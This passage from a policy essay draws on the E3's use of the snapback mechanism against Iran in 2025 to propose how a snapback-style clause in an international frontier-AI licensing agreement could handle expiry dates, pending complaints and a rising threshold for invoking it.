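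Iran had also stopped admitting inspectors after the June 2025 bombing, so the date was not the only thing that had changed. But the E3 had offered Iran a single extension in July, according to a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. This shows how much the deadline mattered, since they would hardly have needed an extension if they had been ready to use the snapback regardless of the deadline. The Middle East Institute noted another reason for haste: Russia would take over the Council's presidency in October.

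An analysis on PubAffairs Bruxelles observed that the E3 would lose their leverage whether they used the snapback or let it expire, and recommended extending the expiry date, which the E3 could not do alone. An AI clause could avoid this problem by lasting as long as any newcomer held a frontier licence. If the parties insisted on an expiry date, the countdown could pause while a complaint was pending, so that a government could give inspectors more time without losing its rights under the clause.

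Newcomers would reasonably object to a threat with no end date, because investors would price it in for decades. One compromise would be to make the clause harder to use as the opening went on. After five years without a serious breach, for example, a notice might need two governments instead of one. A government with doubts about a rival would then have some reason to act in the fifth year, but it could still act later if it found a partner.
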